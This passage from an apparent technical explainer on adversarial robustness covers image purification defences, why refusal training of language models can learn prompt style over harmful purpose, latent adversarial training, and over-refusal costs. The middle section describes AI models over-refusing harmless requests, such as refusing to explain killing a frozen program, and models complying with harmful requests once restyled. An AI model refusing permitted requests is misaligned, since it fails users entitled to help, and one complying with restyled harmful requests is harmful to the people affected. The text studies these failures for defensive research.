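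Purification therefore protects against a wider range of attacks than adversarial training. Without the fine-tuning, AMRM-Pure still scored 50.6% under ℓ∞ attacks and 64.5% under ℓ2 attacks, whereas the ℓ∞-trained network of Laidlaw and colleagues scored 49.0% and 19.2% under the same two budgets. Lin and colleagues, who fine-tune the purifier on attacked images and leave the classifier fixed, report that the benefit extends to spatial attacks. But purification takes extra time. The best version of AMRM-Pure took about 30 seconds to process a batch of 32 small images, and DiffPure took 12 seconds.

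A purifier restores what is typical of its training data, so it does not protect against shortcuts. If it was trained on X-rays with a hospital's metal token in the corner, the token is typical of that data, and the purifier will leave it in the image.

### Language models

An attacker can send a language model any text, in any language and at any length, so the threat model has no natural boundary. Developers collect prompts that have made the model misbehave and train it to refuse them, but the collection covers only methods that someone has already tried. The model can also lower its training loss by recognising the style of those prompts instead of their harmful purpose. If it learns this shortcut, it may comply with a request that has the same purpose but a different style.

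The same pattern appears in models that score text, where it is easier to measure. Tamber and colleagues found that PGD training did not reliably help against inserted content, and neither did training on gradient-guided word swaps, which they describe as the current standard for language models. Training on inserted content usually carried over less to typos and word swaps, though in reward models it carried over better than PGD training did. Training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent results and made some search-ranking models easier to attack.

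Latent adversarial training tries to avoid the need for example prompts by attacking the model's internal activations. If h(x) is the list of activations at some layer for a prompt x, and g is the rest of the model, it minimises

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

where y is the desired answer, such as a refusal. Activations are continuous, unlike words, so a gradient search works as smoothly as it does on pixels. The search also does not have to discover the wording that would produce a bad internal state. It creates the state directly, and one perturbation can stand in for many different prompts that would have a similar effect.

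Training on perturbed activations covers more attacks, but still a limited set. A prompt can move the activations further than the training bound ε, or move them in a layer that the training did not perturb. Some perturbed activations may also correspond to no possible text, in which case the model loses some ability by learning to resist attacks that nobody can carry out.

Both kinds of training can make a model refuse harmless requests. For example, a model that has learned to react to the word "kill" instead of the meaning of the request will refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Small increases in the refusal rate for harmless requests matter because these requests are so common. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and training raises the refusal rate from 80% to 95% for harmful requests and from 1% to 2% for harmless ones. Out of a million requests, the model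 now refuses 150 more harmful ones and 9,990 more harmless ones. A test made up only of attacks would measure only the first change, so developers also need a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

### Probing with several kinds of attack

A probe has the same limitation as the defence, because it finds only features that its allowed changes can affect. The network trained on spatial attacks would seem fairly stable if a researcher tested it only by bending images, although tiny changes in brightness fool it almost every time. Whether a feature counts as non-robust also depends on the attack. In Tramèr and Boneh's example, the weak features are non-robust under ℓ∞, and the strong feature is non-robust under ℓ1.

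On the pneumonia X-rays, different attacks could test for different suspected features. An ℓ∞ attack could test for traces of image compression, and an ℓ1 attack for the metal token. Small shifts of the whole image could test whether the network depends on the token's exact position. A recolouring attack, which alters contrast in a greyscale image, could reveal that the network distinguishes hospitals by their scanner settings. Some patterns may matter only in combination, so attacks should be combined as well as run separately. If an attack finds nothing, a gradient-free attack is a useful check for whether gradient masking is the reason.

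Adding another kind of attack, like adding more attack steps, takes far less extra computation in a probe than in training. Probing also leaves the network unchanged, whereas training against another attack may make the network less robust to the attacks already covered.
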